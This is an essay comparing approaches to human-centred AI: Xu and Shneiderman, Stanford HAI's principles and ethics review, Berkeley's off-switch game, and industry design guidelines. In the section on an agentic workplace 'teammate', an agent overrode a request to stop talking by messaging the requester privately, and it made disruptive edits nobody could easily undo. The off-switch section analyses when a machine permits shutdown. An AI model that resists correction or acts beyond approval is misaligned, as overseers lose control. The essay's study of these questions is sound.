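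Xu's wording on final authority has also loosened. In the tables in the 2021 paper and in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, both ordinary software and AI require human intervention, and a human must be the ultimate decision-maker. In the 2026 table, only ordinary software always requires intervention. For AI, "human oversight and authority remain crucial, while systems may act proactively". Unlike a decision-maker, who chooses before the system acts, an overseer may find out afterwards. Xu may not have intended a concession, since he insists on human leadership in the rest of the chapter, but this difference accounts for most of his disagreement with Shneiderman.

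### The HCAI agent

Serafini and colleagues tried to describe a human-centred agent precisely enough for engineers to build one. European ethics guidelines of 2019 had asked developers to translate principles into constraints on a system's architecture, and the paper was a first attempt. The "HCAI agent" can be software or a robot, and it has five components:

- Observations are everything the agent takes in, from camera images to people's commands.
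- Requirements are what people demand of it, preferably in a formal language, so that a program can check whether it complies.
- Actions change the surroundings or what somebody knows. Classifying a document isn't an action until the agent tells someone the result.
- Explanations give a particular person the reason for an action, in a form that this person can understand and accept.
- Models are the agent's internal picture of people and their surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete.

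Most of these components could belong to any robot. Serafini and colleagues make the agent human-centred by placing four restrictions on it. It must work with people, not compete against them. Its actions must matter directly to them, so an agent that decides on mortgages qualifies but one that steers a satellite doesn't, even if television viewers depend on the satellite. Its goals must not harm the people around it or conflict with their goals. It must not be completely autonomous, and people must always be able to intervene.

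They turn this last rule into a piece of architecture. Some of the agent's observations must detect that a person wants to interrupt what it is doing or planning. An inspector can look for such an input, which is more than most definitions of human-centred AI offer. But a stop request is then only as reliable as any other observation, and the paper treats observations as uncertain:

Obsₜ ~ Pr( · | Envₜ, Agₜ)

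What the agent observes at time t follows a probability distribution that depends on its own state and that of its surroundings, including the people in them. So the agent could miss a request to stop, or mistake something else for one. It could also detect the request and carry on, unless a separate requirement makes it obey.

The rule is stricter in one respect than the programme of Shneiderman, a critic of AI agents. He accepts airbags and implanted defibrillators, but under the rule an AI version of either would not be human-centred, because nobody could intervene in time to stop it.

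### The quarrel over "teammate"

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review of human-AI collaboration, traces the dispute to the 1960s. It links the view of AI as a teammate to Licklider's idea of a symbiosis between people and computers, and the view of AI as a tool to Engelbart's idea of augmenting the intellect.

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book, Shneiderman argues mainly from responsibility, as he did against Maes in 1997. He writes that computers are "never liable or accountable" and expects this to remain true in every legal system. He notes that the US Air Force renamed its "unmanned" aerial vehicles "remotely piloted" to make clear that their operators, who may sit in Nevada, far from the fighting, are responsible for what the drones do.

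Shneiderman also thinks the teammate metaphor produces worse machines. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing what its camera showed, as a human colleague at the scene would have to do, although it could have sent the video, which would have given them more information faster. He objects to designers taking the metaphor literally, but doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates.

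*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports a reply from his critics, who think he confuses a teammate of humans with a human teammate. A search dog is a fair example of the difference. It works closely with its handler and finds things she couldn't, but nobody tries to make it resemble a police officer. If it bites a passer-by, the handler is responsible. This distinction works well for the rescue robot. It helps less with responsibility, because people know that a dog can't be sued, but software that writes polite messages under its own name is easier to mistake for a person.

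The teaming researchers' best argument is that software has changed. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) says that AI agents no longer fit the view of technology as a tool, and calls for new approaches to delegation and to sharing responsibility. Unlike a hammer, an agent can start a job by itself, so it needs rules about which jobs it may start. Designers who insist that an agent is only a tool may not write those rules, and then the agent will start a job that nobody had considered.

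### Sorting hospital scans, twice

An imaginary hospital scans patients with head injuries, a few of whom have bleeding that needs surgery within hours. An algorithm scores each scan for the likelihood of a bleed. The hospital could build either a supertool or a partner around this algorithm.

The supertool does nothing until the radiologist acts. She opens the list of scans, sorts it by the algorithm's score, uses a slider to hide the low scores, looks at the areas the software has highlighted and decides whom to call. She can also put the list back in its old order. If she overlooks a bleed on a scan she has opened, she answers for it. If the algorithm scored the scan so low that the slider hid it, the hospital and the manufacturer also owe an explanation.

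An AI partner acts without waiting for the radiologist. When it finds a probable bleed at three in the morning, it moves the scan to the top of the list and pages the surgeon on call. During the day, if the radiologist marks a high-scoring scan as clear, it prompts her to look again. She is still the leader in Xu's sense, because she can cancel a page and her reading overrules the software's. But if a false alarm pulls the surgeon away from another patient while she is asleep, she has final authority over something she doesn't know is happening. The managers who let the software page surgeons and the company that set the threshold should be held responsible.

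When a scan shows a bleed at three in the morning, an AI partner has the obvious advantage of paging someone, whereas a supertool would score the scan correctly but alert nobody. Shneiderman has a good answer to this. A smoke alarm also goes off without being asked, and nobody calls it a teammate. He could add paging to his design and call the result an active appliance.

So taking the initiative isn't enough to make a machine a partner. The two designs differ more when the software chooses among many possible next steps. Suppose it gets no reply from the first surgeon, tries another, and then orders a second scan that requires a nurse to inject a dye. Designers can test a smoke alarm thoroughly because it does only one thing, but nobody has reviewed this particular sequence of steps, and the injection can't be undone.

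Approval points deal with this better than either label. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore's framework for governing AI says organisations should require human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or user-set limits. The software could then page the surgeon by itself, but a doctor would have to approve the dye. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard and override the outputs of high-risk systems. A hospital could apply both rules without deciding whether its software is a teammate.

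### Evidence from teams with an AI in them

Most experiments on human-AI teams can't settle the argument, because many of the "teammates" behave like supertools. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, classified the experiments in 53 papers. In the common arrangement, the AI recommended something and a person accepted or rejected it. People managed other team members in 20 of the studies, and the AI did so in two. Video games were the most common application. One team was a person and a face-recognition system deciding whom to let into a building. Another was two people and an AI taking aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one kind of team apply to another. Shneiderman could reasonably claim much of this literature as research on tools.

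*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that was much closer to a partner. It had its own account, read its team's chats and documents, and could file bugs, schedule meetings and send messages unprompted. Over 20 teams at a large technology company worked with it, and in five months it produced over 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't.

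The agent's initiative produced some of its best results, such as finding a bug in a way that one engineer thought no human would have tried. It also led to disruptive mistakes. The agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It filled documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences between drafts, and several developers lost a morning to them. When it made a chain of edits in a shared document, the software had no easy way to isolate and undo them.

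Stopping the agent could be awkward too. An engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team channel, and it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback offline. Another participant said the agent would agree to respond less, but she couldn't tell whether or where it had stored the instruction. Neither case involved danger, but a radiologist probably wouldn't accept either response from scan software.

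The study also supports Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. One participant said colleagues had stopped answering requests for help in the chat because the agent had reacted and they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem. In the hospital, a nurse who sees that the software has paged a surgeon might assume the same, even if the surgeon hasn't responded.

Qadri and colleagues reject the word "tool" for the agent because it started tasks and told people what to do. They also reject "teammate" because the agent has no reputation to lose and feels no shame, so the word makes it unclear who is accountable. They prefer "non-human organizational actor", which is accurate but unlikely to catch on. More usefully, they recommend that an agent begin with narrow permissions and gain more as it proves dependable, with a clear record of who in the organisation answers for it.

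The evidence is limited because 11 of the 17 interviewees were software engineers and the authors all work for Google or Google DeepMind. Some of the authors built the agent, though the interviewers did not. The developers also told the agent to be friendly to make people treat it as a teammate, so it is unclear from the interviews how much of the trouble came from its initiative and how much from its personality. An agent with the same initiative but a plainer personality might have annoyed people less.

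Workers seem to want a version of what Xu describes. In a survey for *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), 95% of participants wanted a person to confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision, and 86% wanted a person to keep ultimate authority. They saw control as starting and guiding the work without managing every step. The survey measures what people want from an agent, so it doesn't show that this control would make the agent safer.

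### Partnership as a safety claim

Xu and colleagues connect partnership with safety by warning that if people lack final authority in unexpected situations, the AI's unpredictable behaviour may cause "ethical and safety failures". But it is hard to tell which systems this warning covers. Hughes and Habli found that "human-AI team" can mean almost anything. "Final authority" is also vague, since it could describe a radiologist who approves every page or one who reviews none of them.

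Xu and colleagues mention equally varied harms: a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a market crash and a face-recognition error that led to an innocent person's arrest. A single arrangement between people and machines probably wouldn't reduce all three.

Xu usually compares the performance of a human-AI pair with that of either member working alone. On safety, he contrasts AI under human leadership with fully autonomous systems. Shneiderman also rejects full autonomy for most complex tasks, so that contrast can't show whose approach is safer. That would require comparing AI designed as a partner with AI designed as a supertool.

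Xu's version is also hard to test, because he recommends partnership only if people keep ultimate authority. After an accident, a defender can always say that people hadn't kept it. The hospital could prevent this by specifying in advance that people keep authority if a named doctor who is awake receives every page at the same time as the surgeon and has two minutes to cancel it. It could then run the partner on randomly chosen nights and the supertool on the others. The partner would have failed if patients with bleeds reached surgery no sooner than with the supertool, or if false alarms that the doctor didn't catch did more harm to other patients than the faster surgery prevented.

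## Stanford HAI and other university institutes

University institutes use "human-centred AI" to name a mission. The best known is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy launched in March 2019. In *Opening the Gate* (Stanford HAI, 2019), they trace the institute to a conversation in 2016, when Li told Etchemendy that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of under-represented groups. She wanted philosophers, historians and social scientists to influence the technology too. Li was asking who should shape AI, whereas Shneiderman and Xu disagree about how much a machine should do on its own initiative.

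### The three founding principles

HAI's first principle is that researchers must study and forecast AI's impact on people, and guide its development accordingly. The second is that AI applications should augment human capabilities and not replace humans. The third is that "we must develop Intelligence as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence".

The intelligence principle is about making AI more capable, and it places no restrictions on systems, including on how powerful, autonomous or hard to stop they can be. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for research proposals, lists new machine-learning methods among the topics that fit the principle, so a team with a faster way to train any kind of model could apply. The principle is also in tension with augmentation, because a machine could replace more people as it approaches the flexibility of a human mind.

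The impact principle requires study, but Li and Etchemendy didn't say what finding would make researchers stop. Augmentation is therefore the only principle that rules anything out, and it allowed exceptions from the start. According to Stanford Magazine's *New Institute Prompts Focus on People-Friendly AI* (2019), Etchemendy expected some disruption and thought developers should augment people "whenever possible".

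### The institute after the 2026 merger

In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science and kept the HAI name. James Landay, an HCI researcher who co-founded HAI, runs the combined institute. In 2019 HAI's mission was to advance AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition". HAI now describes its mission as advancing "humanity through AI and data science", and divides its work into scientific discovery, education and AI's effects on society. HAI has kept its three principles, though it now asks only that AI be "inspired by human intelligence", a weaker aim than matching it.

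In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring for AI's Next Era*, Landay says that people have much less time to shape AI than the founders expected, and that the merged institute will "speed and scale" research to match AI's trajectory. Speeding up research is an odd response to a technology that is moving too fast, although research on AI's effects has to be quick to be useful.

According to Stanford University's announcement, *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026), Landay is working to define what "human-centered AI" means in practice, seven years after the institute opened. He wants researchers to weigh the effects on users, communities and society from the start of a project through its maintenance. This resembles human-centred design but also covers people who never use the product.

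HAI's activities are too varied for it to have a single position on autonomy. The AI Index, an annual report on the progress and impact of AI, began in 2017, before HAI existed. The Center for Research on Foundation Models, which Percy Liang launched in 2021, studies large models that developers adapt to many uses. Its researchers test language models and publish an index of how transparent the developers are. HAI's corporate affiliate programme started in 2022 with Accenture as its founding member. The Stanford AI Lab, which dates from 1963, joined forces with HAI in 2025.

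The laboratory builds AI systems, while the index and the foundation-model centre mostly measure systems that others build. These measurements could be evidence for or against a safety claim, but they would be just as useful without the concept of human-centred AI.

### The Ethics and Society Review

HAI can hold up a project through its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) of grant proposals. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein says the ESR began with an email from Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, about a grant they had failed to win. She remarked that university review boards consider risks to a study's participants but not risks to society. Under American rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research. A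 team that trains a surveillance system on existing photographs might therefore need no ethics approval.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the ESR fills this gap. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. In it, they describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks and show how their own design follows them. The statement for the 2026 seed grants, worth up to $75,000 each, is one page long.

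HAI judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of Stanford faculty from departments that include anthropology, computer science, history, medicine and philosophy. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then discusses the most worrying projects and decides which teams have to respond, sometimes more than once. HAI releases the money only after the review is over, and it makes the final decision. The panel had no members from the communities that the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

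In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It required responses from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The ESR can delay a project, but it didn't stop any that year. Its organisers see themselves as coaches and treat a recommendation against funding as a last resort.

Among the researchers who answered a survey about the small grants, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design. Among those who had to respond to the panel, the figure was four out of six (67%). In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made. One engineering team, which was studying well-being in buildings, was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy.

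These are the researchers' own reports. The evaluators had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review. Nobody checked whether the finished research did less harm. In the survey, 73% of respondents thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, which gives researchers a good reason to like the review but is weak evidence about safety.

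By November 2024 the ESR had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of research funding, according to a letter from ESR and Stanford HAI scholars (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Bias was a concern in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The letter's list of common risks doesn't include misalignment. The nearest entry is errors by the AI tool, at 34%. The omission may be reasonable for a panel that reads about diagnostic software and classroom tools, and the scholars acknowledge that the risks will change as the research does.

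### What "augment, not replace" rules out

One of the first large grants the panel reviewed was for AI tutors. The applicants wrote that their software would multiply what teachers could do, and would teach on its own only where no human teacher was available. The panel asked what in the design would make it more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. The applicants replied that research had identified teachers as the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI. They also committed to designing their systems assuming that a teacher is in the room with the student.

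Here the augmentation principle led to a commitment that an inspector could check, but it binds only the researchers. If the finished tutor works well without a teacher, a school short of money may well use it that way.

The 2024 letter is cautious about relying on the principle. It describes a hypothetical team that builds software to advise doctors and recognises that doctors might trust it too much. The team promises to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" clinicians' decisions. The letter says panellists might well find this insufficient on its own and ask how the design puts it into practice. So people affiliated with HAI have pointed out that one of HAI's founding principles is not, by itself, a safety measure.

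The principle also leaves open whether AI mustn't replace tasks, jobs or people. Etchemendy's example was a bank whose analysts used to check a tiny random sample of transactions for money laundering. An AI system now scans every transaction, and the analysts examine only the ones it flags. He called this augmentation, and it probably did make the analysts' work more interesting, but the system now does nearly all the checking.

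Stanford's fundraising page for HAI gives another example under the heading "A helping hand, not a pink slip". Economists at HAI's Digital Economy Lab studied 5,179 customer support agents whose employer had introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14% on average, novices gained the most, and fewer agents left. This is good evidence that the assistant helped the people who used it. But if agents handle 14% more enquiries and the number of enquiries stays the same, the company needs about 12% fewer agents, and whether they keep their jobs depends on their employer.

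Workers want AI to take over some of their tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. The Stanford team includes Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Digital Economy Lab. Each worker saw only tasks from their own occupation, drawn from a set of 844 computer-based tasks taken from a government database. Workers first had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely.

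The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for a high rating was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of the tasks averaged above 3. One person wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation".

Shao and colleagues also devised a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

- H1: the AI does the task entirely alone.
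- H2: it needs minimal human input to do the task as well as possible.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to succeed.
- H5: it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what level each task required. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of the tasks and the same level for 26.9%. For the remaining quarter or so, workers were willing to hand over more to AI than the experts thought feasible. The experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. Those ratings date from early 2025, and the experts would probably place more occupations at H1 now.

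The paper treats the workers' choices as the level of agency they want. But the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so some workers may have been guessing what AI can do. The scale also measures involvement rather than control. For example, a support agent who has to read out whatever the software suggests is involved throughout the task but has no control over what is said.

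Shao and colleagues state that higher levels are "not inherently better" and that developers should build fully autonomous agents for H1 tasks. This is consistent with HAI's principle if "replace" refers to people, but not if it refers to tasks. A travel agent might be glad to lose one dull task, but if AI can do most of her other tasks too, she may still lose her job.

HAI has also scheduled a talk for 30 November 2026 by Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, about automating scientific research. The plan in the notice is to go far beyond what human-led research can achieve by "pointing AI first at itself" and then at every other science. That is hard to describe as augmenting scientists. But HAI can host the talk without endorsing the plan, and a good university also invites speakers who disagree with its mission.

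The grant rules are better evidence of what HAI will support. Augmentation is one of three priority areas in the 2026 call, alongside human impact and intelligence. Applicants must also explain "in what ways, if any" their approach relates to HAI's framework for human-centred research. A project that doesn't augment people can therefore apply, though the ethics panel might ask about its effect on jobs.

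### The institute's critics and its money

HAI's founders were open about their closeness to industry. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), they gave the university's location in Silicon Valley as one reason to put the institute at Stanford. Li was chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud while she was developing the idea. The early advisers included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The philanthropists Steve and Roberta Denning paid for the first seed grants, and Dalio Philanthropies supported the grants for four years, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking*. Stanford HAI's *Grant Programs* lists other grants that are credits for Google's and Microsoft's cloud computing services.

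Ali Alkhatib, then a PhD student in Landay's research group at Stanford, criticised HAI within days of its launch. In *anthropological intelligence* (2019), he argued that human-centred design starts with people and uses whatever solves their problem, and that an institute that starts with AI will always look for reasons to use more of it and is therefore "AI-centered". He also complained that the board had no publicly accountable members and that the organisers had invited Henry Kissinger to the opening event. He wanted HAI to return money from organisations whose existence depends on the spread of AI.

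His argument about design is good, and it agrees with the ISO standard. The fundraising page describes a case that tests it. Daniel Ho, a law professor and HAI senior fellow, found that flawed algorithms made the US tax authority three to five times more likely to audit Black taxpayers. An institute that only promoted AI would be unlikely to publicise this finding. Ho's team then responded much as Alkhatib would have predicted, by developing more accurate predictive models for choosing whom to audit. That may have been the right remedy, since a tax authority needs some way to choose.

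Yarden Katz, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School who wrote *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), makes a broader attack on university AI centres. In DigiLabour's interview *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, he says that the term "AI" made work look new that academics had previously called "big data", a term that Edward Snowden's leaks had linked with mass surveillance. He says the new name brought in money from companies and billionaires and allowed universities to open new centres. Katz thinks this sponsorship helps ensure that the centres won't challenge their sponsors' agenda. He was talking about such centres in general, though Kissinger is on his list of sponsors too. In another interview, with Sirvent, he said he hoped activists would refuse AI and the institutions that sustain it.

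A list of donors shows who could have influenced the research, but not whether they did. Katz's point about which questions researchers ask is easier to check. He complains that bias researchers ask whether an algorithm treats groups equally, when they should first ask whether anyone should use an algorithm at all. Bias is the ESR's most frequent concern, and its panellists usually look for ways to reduce a project's risks, so they are much more likely to tell an applicant to fix a project than not to build it.

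Landay has defended taking companies' money, though not in answer to Katz. In *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (The Stanford Daily, 2024), he said that the affiliates "learn about our point of view, while they also help fund research". He also called there for more transparency about the data in large AI systems and said that companies probably wouldn't want to provide it. So industry funding hasn't stopped him criticising industry, at least on that subject. He also argues that universities differ from AI companies because they publish their work openly. Open publication lets outsiders check a result, but it doesn't show why a funder chose that study over another.

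Some critics work inside the university. In *Stanford, are you awake?*, the Stanford Critical AI Group describes Stanford as "deeply entangled with the AI industry" and says it wants to name these ties to resist them. Unlike Katz, the group does not reject AI.

### Whether the mission is a safety claim

HAI's mission covers all of AI and data science, so it doesn't single out any systems as safer. Its founders worried about bias, inequality and lost jobs, but they didn't say how much a human-centred approach would reduce these problems, or compared with what. No outcome could count against the mission either, since even enormous damage from AI would be a reason to spend more on studying its impact. This isn't a fault in a mission statement, which is meant to attract people and money to a broad set of problems, but it does mean that HAI's name and principles aren't evidence that a system is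 safe.

The ESR comes closer to a safety claim, since its organisers say that review helps researchers reduce the harm their projects might do. It covers an identifiable set of projects, so Stanford could test this claim by using its existing records to compare projects that had more review with similar ones that had less. Panellists' concern scores help determine which teams have to respond, so projects just above and just below the cut-off should be fairly similar. If those above it turned out to be as biased and as easy to misuse as those below, the extra rounds of review would have achieved little.

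### Maryland, Utrecht and Berkeley

Other universities have built institutes around different parts of the idea. The University of Maryland, where Shneiderman founded his laboratory, leads the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which began in 2023 with $20 million, mainly from federal sources. Its researchers want the people whom AI affects to help design it, which partly meets what Alkhatib asked of HAI. Utrecht University belongs to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year Dutch programme on systems in which people and machines together achieve what neither could alone. This aim is closer to Xu's idea of partnership than to Shneiderman's supertools.

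The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has nearly the same initials as HAI but a very different purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Russell thinks the usual way of building AI is dangerous because engineers give the machine a fixed objective, and a capable machine will pursue that objective even if they specified it badly. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour.

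In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. Let U be the value to the person of something the machine is about to do. The machine doesn't know U. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. If she allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0:

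E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. Suppose a software assistant is about to book a non-refundable flight. It estimates a 60% chance that the booking is worth £100 to its user and a 40% chance that it will cost her £100. Booking at once is worth £20 on average. Asking her first is worth £60 on average, because she will refuse whenever the flight is a mistake.

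This is much more specific than anything in HAI's mission, and Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues showed when it fails. If the assistant is certain that she wants the flight, it gains nothing by asking. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only £10, so an assistant that cares only about her interests would do better to book the flight without asking her.

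## Design guidelines from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Apple

Product designers also have to decide whether software should ask the user before it books a flight, and several large technology companies publish guidelines to help with such decisions. A design guideline is a short recommendation about how a product should look or behave, whereas the ISO standard for human-centred design covers how a team should run its project. Guidelines are voluntary, and designers decide how to apply them.

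The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's PAIR research team, is for user experience (UX) professionals, who study and design how people use a product, and for product managers, who decide what goes into it. Its readers often work with an AI model that someone else has trained, and they choose what users see and what users can do about it.

### How Microsoft arrived at 18 guidelines

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared the guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft. It found that Microsoft's set was the shortest and the only one to come with an account of how its authors developed and evaluated it.

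Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, started with 168 recommendations from industry, the press and academic papers. Three of the researchers sorted these into 35 concepts, then cut the list to 20 by removing any that were too vague, too specific or not really about AI. They removed "Build trust" because nobody can design for it directly, and "Establish that the bot is not human" because it applied to only one kind of product, though it would apply to many today.

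Eleven members of the team then each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 guidelines in AI products, and the team dropped or merged the ones they rarely found. It decided that "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate" were both instances of a broader guideline about what software should do when it is unsure, so neither kept its own entry. Cutting rarely used guidelines is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but it favours what products already do. If designers seldom tell users when to take over, that could be a reason to list the advice separately.

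Amershi and colleagues tested the 18 remaining guidelines with 49 people who worked in or studied human-computer interaction, mostly at one large software company. Each person examined one AI feature in a popular product, such as the route planner in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. The test covered 20 products in ten categories and produced 785 responses, after the removal of duplicates and misunderstandings. The product followed the guideline in 313 responses and broke it in 277. Evaluators placed the product in the middle in 89 and thought the guideline didn't apply in 106.

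Products often didn't explain their output. One navigation app called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. The evaluators found the guidelines on social norms and social biases the least clear, and some saw no bias in a product where others found it immediately. For example, one thought a navigation app couldn't be biased, while another pointed out that its walking times assumed a healthy user.

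Amershi and colleagues then reworded nine guidelines that people had confused or found unclear, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one. The final set follows the course of a person's use of a product:

- At the start, make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.
- During use, act or interrupt at a suitable moment, show relevant information, match social norms and mitigate social biases.
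- When the system is wrong, make it easy to call up, dismiss and correct. It should also do less when it is unsure what the user wants, and explain why it did what it did.
- Over time, remember recent interactions, learn from the user's behaviour, change cautiously, invite detailed feedback, show how the user's actions will affect the system, offer overall settings and announce changes.

This work shows that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but not that following them makes a product better. The 277 violations came from some of the most widely used software in the United States, so a product can evidently succeed commercially despite breaking a guideline.

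Eight of the 18 guidelines match principles that Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's authors, had published in 1999. Horvitz had also proposed that software weigh the costs, benefits and uncertainties before deciding whether to act or wait for the user, which is close to the calculation in the off-switch game. Amershi and colleagues left this principle out because engineers settle it when they build the model, and an evaluator can't check it by looking at the screen.

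### Three guidelines and a plane ticket

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads its user's email and calendar and can book travel with her saved card. She lives in Dallas and types, "Get me to San José on Friday morning."

One of Microsoft's guidelines is to make clear how well the system can do what it can do. A small notice that a booking assistant can make mistakes would probably satisfy this guideline, since an evaluator in the Microsoft study gave a music service credit for the words "we think you'll like". It would be far more useful to tell users, for example, that the assistant got the city or the date wrong in 2 out of 100 bookings in the company's tests, because they would then know what to check and how carefully.

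Another is to "scope services when in doubt", which means asking a question or offering less when the user's goal is unclear. The assistant could ask whether she means California or Costa Rica, or show her flights to both without buying either. But this only works if the software is uncertain, a weakness it shares with the machine in the off-switch game. If she has flown to California six times, the assistant may follow the guideline about learning from her behaviour, become confident that she is going there again, and buy the ticket without asking.

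Under Microsoft's guidelines, correction should also be easy. A user booking a flight through an assistant can change the city with a tap before the purchase, but an edit button won't get her money back afterwards if the fare is non-refundable. The Microsoft study's example of good correction was a voice assistant that let people tap to edit a reminder, which they can do without losing anything. For the flight, she needs the assistant to pause before it pays. The 18 guidelines don't include getting approval before an action that the user can't undo.

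### Google on automating and augmenting

Google's guidebook starts earlier in a project. Google PAIR's chapter *User Needs* recommends finding a problem that people really have, then working out whether AI would solve it better than a simple rule. Google lists cases where AI probably won't help. For example, a cancel button should stay in the same place, and a navigation app shouldn't send people off-road to save a few seconds, because the consequences of an error are too serious.

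If AI suits the problem, the team considers whether to automate the task or augment the person doing it. Google suggests automating tasks that are boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous, and tasks that people lack the knowledge or ability to do. It helps if the people who currently do the task agree on the correct way to do it. Google suggests augmentation for tasks that people enjoy or need to take personal responsibility for, and for tasks where the stakes are high or people can't easily put what they want into words. Its examples of people in high-stakes jobs are pilots, doctors and police officers. The same person may want both automation and augmentation, for example using a rice cooker's automatic setting on a busy weeknight but making sushi rice by hand at the weekend.

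Most of this is sensible, but two of the criteria conflict. Dangerous tasks are candidates for automation and high-stakes tasks are candidates for augmentation, and many tasks are both. Google's example of a dangerous task is finding a gas leak, which a sensor does better than a person can by smell. Automating the detection seems right, but that doesn't settle whether the sensor should also be able to cut off a hospital's gas supply. The chapter has no rule for deciding which criterion takes priority.

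Google's reason for leaving people in control when the stakes are high also differs from Shneiderman's. Google explains in the chapter that people often want to stay in control, or have to, sometimes because the law requires it. This claim is about preferences and duties, and it could be true even if the person made more mistakes than the machine. The chapter lists "improved human safety" among the ways to measure successful automation, while its list for augmentation has enjoyment, control, responsibility and creativity. Google also includes physical safety among the stakes that are a reason for people to stay in control, with the example of getting someone off a tall ladder, but lists it as a measure only for automation.

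Shneiderman objected in 2020 that Google "buys into the need to choose" between automation and augmentation. The chapter on Google's site still includes the sentence he quoted, about whether to automate a task or augment a person's ability to do it. Google PAIR's worksheet *User Needs + Defining Success* also has an exercise called "Augmentation versus automation", in which teams research what users think about each. A team that fills in the worksheet could easily conclude that it has to pick one.

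Shneiderman conceded that Google's authors were open to combining automation and augmentation, and the chapter supports this. Google says that automated tasks should almost always leave room for human oversight, and suggests letting users preview, test, edit or undo what the AI does. A task automated this way has high automation and a fair amount of human control, which is what Shneiderman wants. Google's example of augmentation is design software that resizes a picture and finds matching colours while a person designs a T-shirt. Each of those steps is automated, so whether the software counts as automation or augmentation depends on whether one considers the individual steps or the whole design task.

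For some tasks, people do have to choose between doing the work themselves and having a machine do it. Someone who wants to write a song, or tell a relative how she feels about him, wants to do it herself, and a preview and an undo button wouldn't make up for handing it to a machine. Shneiderman agrees, since he sets aside part of his chart for piano playing and baking. His complaint seems fair about Google's headings but less fair about its advice.

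The chapter also includes advice closer to Stuart Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives. Google asks designers and product managers to work with engineers on the "reward function", the formula that defines success for an AI system. It asks them to imagine the system optimising that formula perfectly and consider what would happen to users, their families and society. Sending people to the best web page for their search passes this test, but holding their attention all day might not. The question is a good one, although a team with an attention target may judge its own product too leniently.

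### IBM and Apple

In 2020, IBM's design site covered more ground than Microsoft's list, with sections on ethics, accountability and fairness. It also encouraged designers to make people fond of a system, even emotionally attached to it. Shneiderman rightly questioned this. People tend to forgive those they are fond of, so a user who is fond of her assistant may check its bookings less carefully. He approved of IBM's maxim that "imperceptible AI is not ethical AI", and quoted it when discussing the Boeing software that pilots hadn't been told about. IBM has since published six principles for generative AI. syntaxstream's *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction* summarises them together with Google's guidebook, and the combined advice includes designing for variable, imperfect output.

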